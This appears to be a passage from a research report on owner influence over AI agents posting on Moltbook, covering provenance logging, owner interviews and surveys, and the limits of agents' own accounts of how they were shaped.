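A log that records only the agent's actions can't show who influenced them. For each action, and for each edit to the agent's files, it would also have to record which inputs the model had received and whether each came from the owner, a stranger, another agent, the platform or a scheduled task. It would have to identify senders by more than a display name, because some people in the experiment successfully impersonated others. Investigators could then replay the events without one person's message and test whether the agent still took the action.

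### What owners say about their agents

When there are no logs, researchers can ask the owners. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents in July and August 2026. They had approached the owners of 50 agents whose writing was unusually varied and distinctive and 50 whose writing was more typical. All 11 identified as male and had set up their agents themselves, and eight had backgrounds in technology.

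Their accounts include private decisions that would be hard to infer from posts. One owner first focused the agent on the cost of food, then broadened the focus to finance when it kept responding to the same material. Another avoided giving his agent a fixed task and talked with it at length about books and culture, which he called giving it "a library card". If a third owner's agent wrote generically, he would change the "seed", his small set of starting ideas, rather than individual posts. By contrast, one owner "didn't really care too much" what his agent wrote, as long as it earned votes and nobody flagged it as spam.

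In the survey of 53 owners, about 94% had changed their agent's set-up, and roughly two-thirds made changes at least once a week. Owners whose agents wrote about more varied subjects did not intervene significantly more often than the others. But among owners who had made a change, 39% of this group had most recently adjusted model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of the others. This answer could cover both switching to another model, which is selection, and giving the same model new material, which is owner influence.

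Among owners with more varied agents, 69% used originality as one of their main criteria for judging the agents, compared with 39% of other owners. The 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 52 percentage points. The owners with more varied agents may have steered them toward originality, or kept the set-ups that happened to produce it. They may also have come to value originality because their agents showed it. Asking owners what they wanted before they started, and which drafts, models and personality files they discarded, would help tell these explanations apart. The discarded attempts do not appear on Moltbook, but they are the best evidence of selection within one owner's experience.

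Owners' accounts of their agents are least reliable when the owners don't know the answer or have a reason to hide it. Rathbun's owner couldn't date two important lines and had a strong reason to play down their own involvement. Ordinary owners may also forget short instructions or take credit for what the model would have done anyway. The survey covered only agents whose writing was more distinctive than average, and 53 of the 285 owners invited gave usable answers. Owners who pay little attention to their agents were probably less likely to reply.

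Lai and colleagues also had the interviewed owners ask their agents four standard questions and return the answers unedited. The questions were about what the agent did on Moltbook, how its owner had shaped this, whether it had influenced its owner, and what a future version should keep. Six owners sent answers. One of them used his agent for investment analysis and wanted angles he hadn't considered, and his agent recommended a "Bias toward the non-obvious precedent". The agent whose owner had talked about books wrote that it waited for "something that feels true".

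The answers fit what the owners had said, but they aren't independent confirmation. An agent can read its files and repeat what its owner wanted, and it can't compare itself with the same model under another owner. Rathbun's description of its own personality file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," has the same limitation. Researchers could learn more by asking copies of each agent the four questions, giving some copies the default files and others another owner's files. If the copies also said they wait for something that feels true, the phrase would probably come more from the model than from the owner.
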